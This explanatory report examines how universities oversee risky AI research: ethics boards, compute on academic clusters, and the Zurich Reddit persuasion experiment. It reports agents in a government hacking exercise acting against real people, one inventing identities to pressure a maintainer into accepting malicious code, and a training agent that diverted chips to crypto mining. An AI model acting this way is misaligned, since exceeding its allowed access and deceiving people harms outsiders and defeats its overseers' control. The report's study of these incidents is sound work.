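# Safety oversight of university AI research and academic computing clusters

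## What makes a university AI experiment risky, and who is responsible for it?

University researchers train AI models, retrain models that others have released, and test what models can do. They often work on an academic cluster, a large shared computer run by or for universities, to which many research groups submit jobs. Safety oversight of this research consists of the reviews, permissions and technical controls meant to keep experiments from hurting anyone. Much of it is older than modern AI. Ethics boards, which review research on human participants, came from medicine, and biosafety committees, which review work with microbes and altered DNA, came from genetic engineering. Americans call an ethics board an institutional review board (IRB), while the British usually say research ethics committee. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) note this difference in *Ethics Review of AI research*,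 which describes how Oxford went about revising its own system.

Two technical changes have widened what a small research group can do. First, anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, so a group can build on a model that someone else spent heavily to train. Second, researchers can now connect a model to tools to create an AI agent, which can take actions such as running commands as well as write text.

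### Five kinds of harm

Universities have the longest experience with harm to participants. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment in which they posted AI-generated messages in a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The forum's members did not know about the experiment and had not consented to it, which became a central complaint, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide a service, and that researchers owe them an account of the risks even when the risks are low.

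Misused results can also hurt people who never took part in the research. Elisa Hurley, executive director of PRIMR, a US research ethics association, cites the man who killed ten Black people in a Buffalo grocery store and used recent genetics research to justify his racism. She writes that science has historically tolerated this risk for the sake of academic freedom and on the assumption that peer review would weed out bad work. But weeding out bad work doesn't prevent the misuse of dual-use research, whose results could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as the people who repair the flaws, and better science makes it more useful to both.

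AI agents can harm outsiders without anyone intending it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It cautions that it saw only a small number of events and that the conditions were unusual, because staff had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

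Still, the behaviour began on 25 July and the alarm came on 28 July, from general security monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the test. AISI tests dangerous capabilities professionally and has its own security team, so a typical doctoral project would probably do no better.

An experiment can also damage the machine it runs on and disrupt the work of everyone else who uses it. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent being trained by an Alibaba team diverted some of the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency, without any instruction to do so. The company's firewall had flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The chips belonged to the company, but on an academic cluster the mining would have taken computing time from other groups' research. People steal computing time too. US prosecutors have charged a Canadian man with hacking universities and hijacking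 their computers to mine cryptocurrency (Paganini, *U.S. Charges Canadian Man in Alleged Hack of University Supercomputers*, 2026).

Finally, someone can steal a project's models or data. In 2026 vendors on a Chinese shopping site offered medical data from 500,000 volunteers of UK Biobank, a research database. Its chief executive, quoted in Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, said that the data had gone to researchers at three academic institutions and that the listings breached the contract those institutions had signed. Alibaba, which owns the site, removed the listings before any sale. *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that hackers forced the shared research machine offline after stealing credentials for more than 4,500 users, and that its operator did not know what had left the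 network. As far as anyone has reported, neither case involved an AI model, but a trained model is a set of files, so a thief with the right password can copy it.

### Why a university is not run like a company

A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can write a safety framework, which is a published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and order its staff to follow it. It can also keep a dangerous result secret. A university president has far less power over what a professor studies. Academic freedom is the principle that scholars choose their own questions and publish their answers without asking the administration, and many universities back it with a commitment to openness. Under Columbia University's *Obligations and Responsibilities*, for instance, the university takes no part in classified research, seeks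 no security clearances, and will not control access to information under any security regulation.

Responsibility rests at the project level with the principal investigator, the researcher (usually a professor) who leads the project. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Roles and Responsibilities* makes this person responsible for the design, conduct and reporting of the research, and for directing compliance, money and staff. Under the University of Oregon's *Investigator Responsibilities*, the faculty adviser also takes on the principal investigator's duties when a student leads a study of human subjects.

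Above the principal investigator, authority is divided among parallel offices. The department employs the professor and houses the students, but its head does not ordinarily approve individual research questions. Central offices each oversee one set of rules. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research Compliance Responsibility Assignments*, a long chart of who handles what, lists research integrity, export controls and research security separately, along with the roles of deans, lawyers and divisional officers. At Oxford, as Kerasidou and colleagues explain, the central ethics committee sets policy and delegates all application reviews to departmental and interdivisional subcommittees.

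Such a system can fail to reach any decision. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes one case. An AI company granted Lavinda, a principal investigator at a US university, a 25-seat workspace for her research team. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so she asked the department whether her intended use complied and who would approve it. She received a ticket, but eighteen days later she had received no answer, no request for documents and no name of anyone who could decide. This is a single first-person account, and she notes that nobody refused her, but it shows that a university can have a detailed AI policy and still leave a researcher without a decision.

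### From idea to release

While a project is still an idea, the principal investigator is normally the only person who can turn it down. For a doctoral student, this is the adviser. The student does not have to consult colleagues or the head of department.

The funder is usually the first outside party involved in an experiment. It can reject a proposal or attach conditions to a grant, while the experts who review proposals for it usually only make recommendations. The university's own grants office can hold back an application that breaks the rules. Grant conditions about AI are rare, at least in the United States. Lavinda cites a study by Bateyko and Levy, who analysed more than 40,000 federal funding notices and read by hand the 407 that mentioned AI. They found that agencies promoted the technology but seldom used grant terms to govern what happened to it afterwards. Stanford has made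 funding for some of its AI research depend on a societal-harm review, which asks how a project could harm people who are not its participants. Many student projects are never submitted to a funder because they run on a grant that the adviser already holds.

If a project involves human participants, an ethics board weighs the risks to them against the benefits to society and the interests of the researchers. In the US, the study cannot start without the board's approval. For riskier studies, the University of Nevada, Reno's *25. Responsibilities* also requires a senior official to verify that the design is sound and that the investigator has the skill and resources to carry it out. Boards can seek advice from elsewhere on campus. For example, Cornell's chief information security officer regularly attends its board's meetings, according to the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance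 (2024).

Not all university ethics committees have the power to refuse an experiment. Zurich's committee warned the Reddit researchers that their experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university told reporters that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. *Pushing the Limits* (2026), which proposes that ethics boards consider the environmental impact of computing, describes university researchers as subject to ethical oversight "in theory at least". In the United States, even this theoretical oversight is narrower, since federal rules direct boards not to consider the long-range effects of the findings.

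Two other bodies have a say in particular kinds of work. A biosafety committee can refuse experiments with living material. The University of Virginia's committee was responsible for reviewing work with microorganisms and recombinant DNA, according to a university web page from 2009 or earlier. A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design biological material, such as proteins or genomes. Work with one involves no microorganisms or recombinant DNA while it stays on a computer (in silico research). The research security office deals with foreign interference, theft and export controls, which are laws that restrict sending sensitive technology or knowledge abroad. It can hold up a transfer that needs a government licence, but it advises on most other matters.

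To use a shared cluster, the project then needs an allocation, which is a grant of computing time. The cluster's managers or an allocation committee can refuse it, sometimes with outside reviewers advising on the science. Clusters tend to count allocations in processor-hours, while people who study or regulate AI more often count the FLOP (single arithmetic operations) used to train a model. An allocation therefore does not translate directly into the usual measure of training compute.

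Once a job is running, cluster staff can kill it directly or suspend the user's account, and the university's information security team can cut a machine off from the network. The principal investigator has a duty to supervise the work and can stop it at any time. An ethics board can suspend a study it approved, but it has no way of seeing what a program is doing while it runs. Other people on campus can raise an alarm if they notice a problem.

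The authors decide whether to release their work, which means the paper and often the code and trained model too. A journal or conference can reject the paper, but it cannot stop them from posting the same text online. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) says that the major AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks or impose conditions on publication, and argues that they should ask authors to disclose foreseeable risks. Retraction Watch reported that Zurich's ethics committee held that blocking publication was outside its remit. The researchers dropped their paper themselves amid the outcry. Release is the hardest step to undo, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

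### A hypothetical project

A hypothetical project can test each of these checks. A doctoral student in computer science at a US university downloads an open-weight model and obtains an allocation on a shared academic cluster. She retrains the model to act as an agent that finds and exploits software flaws, to show that an attacker could do the same. The agent attacks only copies of real programs in an isolated test environment. Her adviser is the principal investigator and already holds a grant broad enough to cover the work. The student recruits no participants, collects no personal data and handles no biological material. She hopes to publish a conference paper and release the code and the retrained model so that others can check her results.

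Her experiment risks four of the five harms. Criminals could use what she releases, the agent could access systems outside its test environment or disrupt the cluster, and someone could steal the agent before she decides whether to publish it. The experiment does not risk the fifth, harm to participants, which is the one her university's ethics board exists to prevent.

Such a project is plausible. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents could turn a known flaw into a working attack, using 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. Academic researchers at Berkeley and three other institutions designed the benchmark and the method, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped to run some of the experiments. Within two hours per task, the best agent succeeded on 157 tasks and the second best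 on 120. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, succeeded on four. The team calls the skill inherently dual-use because defenders need it to judge which flaws are severe, but attackers with little expertise could also use it. A benchmark can also contribute to an accident. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) counts 22 incidents with AI agents, all but one in tests, training or evaluation, and OpenAI attributed its own incident partly to impossible tasks in ExploitGym.

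The open-weight model's low score doesn't show that the student's project is harmless, because the score is for the model as released and she plans to retrain hers specifically for this task. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safeguards off, but under trusted-access programmes, in which a developer decides who may use a model that way and can withdraw permission. The student is working without the companies, and nobody has that control over a model she has already downloaded.

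## How much computing power do universities have, and what could they build with it?

The student in the hypothetical project can download her model without asking anyone, but she needs chips to retrain it. Training a frontier model from scratch generally takes enormous amounts of computing, so the people who run large clusters could catch dangerous work of that kind. Most other things a university might do with AI take much less, so a university without a large cluster still has reason to worry about dangerous work.

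### The machines

AI runs mostly on GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Their computing power is usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100. Many research centres bought the GH200 instead, which joins a GPU of the same generation to a conventional processor. For training, a GH200 performs about as well as an H100.

American academics can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that began in 2024 and allocates time on machines at universities and national centres. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the systems available in September 2025. The two largest H100-class systems were Vista at the University of Texas, with 608 chips, and DeltaAI at the University of Illinois, with 456. Machines in San Diego, Pittsburgh and at Purdue added 296, for a total of 1,360.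 The programme also offers older chips and access to some companies' clouds and models. Clusters that serve a single university tend to have hundreds of chips. Princeton's language-model initiative, for example, bought 300 H100s.

Europe has concentrated its chips in fewer places. *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025) counts 24,000 GH200s in JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, 10,752 in Alps at Lugano in Switzerland, and 4,480 GPUs of the same generation in MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GH200s. Chinese institutions have largely stopped submitting their machines to the international supercomputer rankings, so comparable figures for China are hard to find.

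Public machines used to make up most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that companies' share grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private ones grew 2.7-fold. Much of the remaining public computing isn't academic. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the largest known public AI supercomputer in May 2025 was El Capitan, which belongs to Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, a cluster owned by the company xAI.

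The true public share is probably well under a fifth. The trade blog Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) points out that Epoch's cluster data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's GPU-cluster performance, and governments announce the size of their machines more readily than companies do. The Decoder (2026) reported in January 2026 that world capacity, estimated from chip sales, had passed 15 million H100 equivalents. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Vista, DeltaAI, MareNostrum 5, Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER together have about 46,000 chips, or 0.3% of 15 million. This count excludes many smaller campus clusters, but those would need about 700,000 chips between them to raise the academic share to even 5%.

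### From chips to training runs

To estimate the largest model that a machine could train, multiply four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak is the speed the manufacturer advertises. For the GPUs in Alps, *Democratizing AI* (2025) gives it as 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁵. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, so 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run job.

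Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so Vista could perform 608 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, in that time. The table below applies the same assumptions to other machines and shows how long each would take to reach 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which lawmakers have used as thresholds for regulating AI models. It assumes all the chips are H100s, which is only approximately true for Colossus.

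| Machine | Chips | FLOP in 30 days | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaAI | 456 | 5 × 10²³ | 21 months | 17 years |
| Vista | 608 | 6 × 10²³ | 16 months | 13 years |
| MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 65 days | 21 months |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 53 days | 17 months |
| Alps | 10,752 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 27 days | 9 months |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 12 days | 4 months |
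| Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 35 hours | 2 weeks |

On these figures, the largest European academic machines could compete, but the American ones could not, because nobody would spend 13 years on one model. However, every row assumes that the operator shuts out all other users and gives every chip to a single job that runs without failing.

### What an allocation buys

Most researchers get a very small share of one of these machines, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour). At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, so reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours.

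The EU's "fast lane" for its AI supercomputers grants up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, according to Lemke and Schneider. That is enough to run 23 GPUs continuously for three months, and it provides about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of 10²⁵. Researchers who need more can apply for large-scale access, which lasts up to a year. American requests can be similar in size. A sample request that Michael and Middelkoop present as excellent is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another type of chip. The team planned to split the GPU-hours among about 200 training runs, so each would get about 250 GPU-hours, or at most 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

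Real projects often get less computation from each GPU-hour than the formula implies. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a European language model that took about 250,000 GPU-hours to train, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Training used 5.7 × 10²² FLOP in total, with utilisation averaging 21%. The speed per chip was about a sixth of that assumed in the table, so the project used as many GPU-hours as five fast-lane allocations but did less training computation than one allocation should allow in theory.

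A research group with enough money could bypass the allocation system, because anyone can rent GPUs from a cloud company. At the €2 per GPU-hour that the EngGPT2 team assumed, 7 million hours would cost about €14 million. Few academic research groups have that much to spend on one experiment.

### The largest academic model

The training run that has come closest to 10²⁵ operations on an academic machine produced Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, call it a first for academia at that size. The main run lasted roughly three months and used up to 4,096 GPUs, for a total of over 6 million GPU-hours.

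The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), reports that training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A common rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion is 6.3 × 10²⁴. Dividing the reported total by the GPU-hours shows that the GPUs ran at a little over 30% of their peak speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 9 million GPU-hours.

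The Swiss team has since trained the model further. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 1.5 million GPU-hours of extra pretraining for the 70-billion-parameter version. If the chips worked as efficiently as before, the model's total is now about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Another update of the same size would take it past 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper also shows how much computing goes into work other than the main training run. The logged production runs used about 2 million GPU-hours, while the whole project received 9 million.

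A professor could not have trained Apertus unnoticed. It was a national project, and Coles and colleagues include engineers from the supercomputing centre, Nvidia and the computer manufacturer HPE. Staff manually reassigned parts of the machine from other uses to help the team meet its deadlines, and wrote custom code when one of the model's components would not run at scale. Anyone attempting a training run of this size on an academic cluster will need its operators' help for months, so the operators will at least know about it.

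Jobs that add little to a count of training FLOP, such as web crawling, can still cause unexpected problems for a computing centre. During the Apertus project, someone used the centre's machines to crawl the web, partly to check which sites had opted out of AI training. The centre has an external connection of 400 gigabits per second, and the traffic was heavy enough to trigger alerts at internet providers because it looked like an attack meant to knock websites offline. Coles and colleagues write that if others had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists with no connection to Apertus would have lost services they relied on. The centre has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

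Apertus is considerably less capable than the leading commercial models. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the project does not aim to compete with companies' frontier models.

### The frontier takes less computing than outsiders thought

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The JUPITER supercomputer could in theory supply that much in four months. Until recently it seemed safe to assume that a frontier model needed far more computing than any university could provide. Kaplan attributes the low totals to fast progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also includes a curve of how well the company's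 successive models predict text after their initial training, published in response to a similar release by OpenAI.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this really bad news for plans to control AI by watching large clusters. The reasoning behind one such plan was that researchers could safely publish better algorithms, because anyone with enough chips to exploit them would be monitored. If far fewer chips are needed than the planners thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so the largest may well have used more.

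A university that used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model would not produce a Claude model, however. Anthropic has methods, data and staff that universities lack. It also thinks it trains models more efficiently than its commercial rivals, co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that computing remains an important foundation for AI research. The computing total for a finished model also excludes the many smaller experiments a company runs before it settles on a final recipe.

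Still, methods improve and some of them spread. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to place models and tests on a single scale, even when the models had not been evaluated on the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that reaching a given level of ability takes about one-sixth as much computing each year. At that pace, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, less than half of what Apertus used. Within three years, Vista could train such a model in a month.

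Universities probably won't gain that quickly. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, and some methods may work less well at small scale. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a new design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many innovations work like this, a group with a small allocation gets little from an idea that greatly improved a frontier lab's results. By the time a university can reproduce today's best models, the labs will have better ones. That lag matters a great deal in a race but less for safety, because a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one comes out.

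### Projects that need little computing

Biological AI tools show that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its academic partners released in 2025, is among the larger ones. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and RNA. By the six-operations rule, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what Apertus used. Many useful tools are far smaller. ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein-design program from the University of Washington, has fewer than 2 million parameters.

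Retraining an existing model costs even less. By the same rule, training an open-weight model the size of Apertus on 100 million tokens of new text, the equivalent of several hundred long books, would take 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 1/160,000 of the computing that went into the original model. It would take around 30 GPU-hours, or €60 at the price the EngGPT2 team assumed. All of EngGPT2's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, took 4,000 of its 250,000 GPU-hours, worth about €8,000.

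Retraining an existing model can change its capabilities a lot, even when it takes little computing power. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's comparison of three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). They were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A university can add this stage to a model that someone else has paid to train. However, Epoch AI notes that when the EU drafted its AI Act, initial training accounted for 90 to 99% of the computing that went into a model, and that later stages can now use a significant amount too.

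The student's project is of this kind, because an agent learns to exploit software flaws mainly by trying. If her agent has 70 billion parameters and makes 100,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, the whole project takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming about two operations per parameter per token to generate the text and another six to learn from all of it. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2,000 GPU-hours. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, so she might need three times as many. Even 6,000 GPU-hours is about an eighth of a European fast-lane allocation, and DeltaAI has enough chips to supply it in 13 hours.

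## What do ethics boards check, and what do they miss?

The student can use those 6,000 GPU-hours without asking her university's ethics board. In the United States, a board's authority comes mainly from the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. *Protection of Human Subjects* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) contains the current text. The rule covers human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and many universities choose to apply it to their other human research. Whether a project needs a board's approval depends on a series of definitions, and most model training falls outside them.

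### How a project reaches a board

The project must first count as research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A student who trains a model in order to publish a paper about it is doing research in this sense, while a journalist or biographer is not.

It must also involve a human subject, a living person about whom the researcher obtains information. The researcher might interview the person or change something in their surroundings to see how they react, or might obtain, use or generate private information that is easy to trace to them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or if they gave it for a particular purpose and could expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record.

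Some research on human subjects is exempt. Researchers can reuse identifiable information if it is publicly available. They can run surveys and interviews if, for example, they record the answers anonymously or a leak would not harm participants. They can also test "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults play an online game, if the participants agree beforehand. This last exemption covers experiments that deceive participants only if they agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them.

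The board does not always decide whether a project is exempt. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the 1981 version of these rules, it dropped a plan to make researchers file a justification for each exemption they claimed. Some critics had complained that the plan showed distrust of researchers. The department let institutions set their own procedures. Many universities now have board staff decide, but the staff only see a project if the researcher realises that the rules might apply and submits it.

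A project that is not exempt can get an expedited review if it belongs to a listed type and carries no more risk than daily life. One experienced board member can approve it, but only the full board can refuse it. The full board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the university. Among other things, it checks that the design keeps risks to subjects low, that the expected benefits justify those risks, that subjects will give informed consent where required, and that the researchers will protect private data. It can approve the project, demand changes or refuse it. University officials can turn down a project the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has refused.

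### Why most model training never gets that far

Most training data do not involve a human subject in the legal sense. A language model learns from a great deal of writing by and about living people, but much of it comes from public web pages, so it is not private. Even if a university counted these people as human subjects, the exemption for public information would usually apply. The student's data fit the definition even less, because they consist of programs, known flaws and records of her agent's attempts.

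Some AI research is harder to classify. People who rate a model's answers interact with researchers, but the information they provide is arguably about the answers, not themselves. Researchers can also use a model to guess someone's age or politics from their public posts. The definition of a human subject includes people about whom researchers generate private information, but it is unclear whether such a guess counts as private information. The Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to re-examine at least every four years what makes information identifiable and to consider which new technologies can produce identifiable information.

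Suppose the student recruited ten volunteers to find out whether beginners could use her agent. Someone would have to decide whether the study was exempt. If it was not, a board would review what she had told the volunteers and what would happen to their data. Under federal rules, the board should not consider what a criminal could do with the agent once she released it.

### The clause on long-range effects

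Under the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)), an ethics board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. However, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks for which it is responsible. A board can therefore credit a project with the value of its findings but is not supposed to hold their misuse against it. In *AI Governance at Stanford*, the Stanford bioethicist David Magnus quotes the clause and concludes that the downstream impact of AI is outside a board's purview.

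The clause began as a recommendation from a national commission that Congress created in 1974, after the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. When the government proposed adopting it, a few members of the public called it unclear and asked for its removal, while a few others supported it. The Department of Health and Human Services kept it, explaining briefly that boards should consider only the risks and benefits that may result from conducting the research, not its long-range effects on public policy.

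The wider dispute over the rules helps explain why people wanted such a limit. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009) describes how social scientists fought the spread of ethics boards into their fields. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool joined the fight after MIT's board told a colleague in 1975 that he could not interview Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing. The board feared someone might use the interviews against the activists. Pool thought such rules attacked free speech and the idea of a university. Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's board, accepted that social research can humiliate or upset people but called such harm "the necessary price for a free society".

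Pool and Pattullo were arguing about interviews and surveys, but their worry applies more strongly to a board that can judge a study's political consequences. For example, a study might show that a welfare programme is useless. If legislators then cut the programme, its recipients would suffer, and without the clause a board could refuse the study for that reason. According to the Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, the psychologist Stephen Ceci and colleagues found signs in 1985 that boards rejected politically charged studies more often than comparable studies of less controversial subjects. The finding was tentative and is now four decades old.

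Critics of the current rules argue that they rely too much on consent. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* (2024) is about brain scanners that researchers can take into homes and schools, but its argument applies to other research too. The American rules focus on participants and assume that collecting data is acceptable if they agree to it. But participants can expose people who have not agreed. A genetic study can reveal facts about a participant's relatives, and data from a few members of a small tribe can support conclusions about the rest. A released hacking agent is a more extreme case, since none of the people attacked with it would have agreed to be part of the research.

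These two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The academic-freedom argument is strongest where harm depends on how voters and legislators respond to a finding, because a board that blocks the study is taking sides in a political dispute. It is weaker where the research produces a tool that anyone can download and use. The clause doesn't distinguish between these cases. Its only example is public policy, but its wording covers any long-range effect of applying the knowledge.

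The commission still thought that these effects could matter to an institution's own decision about whether to allow the research, and that a board could advise on them. University officials can still refuse research on such grounds, but they need a way to identify the projects that raise these concerns. Stanford set up a separate review to do this.

Even without the clause, the student's original project would not go before a board, because it would still have no human subjects. The clause also doesn't stop boards from considering accidents. If her agent broke into a stranger's computer during a test, the damage would come from conducting the research, while the clause concerns only the effects of applying its findings. Boards don't consider such accidents because the test for approval covers only "risks to subjects". The requirement to report unexpected problems does include risks to "subjects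 or others", but it applies only to research the Common Rule already covers.

### The Zurich experiment

The Common Rule does not bind Swiss universities, but the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit shows how a review of risks to participants can fail even when it takes place. In a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the anonymous researchers described testing how persuasive language models are in ordinary life. Many earlier experiments had used paid participants who knew researchers were observing them, which might have changed how they behaved.

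They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members. If a reply changes the mind of the person who posted an opinion, that person awards it a mark called a delta, so the forum came with a ready-made measure of persuasion. Over the four months to March 2025, the researchers' accounts commented on 1,061 posts. Software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post itself.
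- In the personalised condition, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models that wrote the reply could use these guesses.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model chose among them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers said that one of them had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

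| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments therefore earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. However, the researchers excluded every post that its author or someone else later deleted, leaving 478 of the original 1,061. If people's reactions to the comments affected which posts were deleted, the rates could be too high or too low. The results for the personalised and generic conditions are almost the same, so profiling the users, probably the most intrusive part of the experiment, had no clear benefit.

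The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. According to the moderators' post, which Retraction Watch quoted, the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. 404 Media printed the researchers' instructions to the profiling model. In them, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

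### What the committee advised

An ethics committee in Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan. The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not take all of this advice. They later admitted to breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and they had planned to tell its members only after the experiment ended. The committee's advice was not binding, because the university holds researchers responsible for their own projects. The draft states that the committee "approved" the study but does not mention the committee's reservations.

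The researchers defended their decision in a note that Retraction Watch reproduced. They pointed out that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their own views, and said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the rules but thought the subject important enough to justify it. The draft also justifies the study on the grounds that malicious actors could use the same methods to sway public opinion or interfere in elections, and it reports that no forum member had said they suspected AI was writing the comments. The researchers concluded that platforms need better ways to detect such accounts. Good evidence for that conclusion has to come from a realistic experiment, not one in which everybody knows about the AI.

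Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, and said that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried that people on the forum may stop arguing in good faith if they suspect they are talking to bots. The moderators said they often help researchers who approach them first. They also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on unwitting members. This weakens the claim that there was no other way to study the question, though a downloaded archive can't show whether a new AI comment would change the mind of the person it answers.

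After the moderators complained, the university told them that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It declined to suppress the paper, saying that the project had yielded important insights and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. By then the draft was circulating online, and Retraction Watch had saved and linked to a copy. The university promised to investigate and examine how it assesses such projects. The committee said it intended to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them begin.

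### Would a stronger committee have stopped it?

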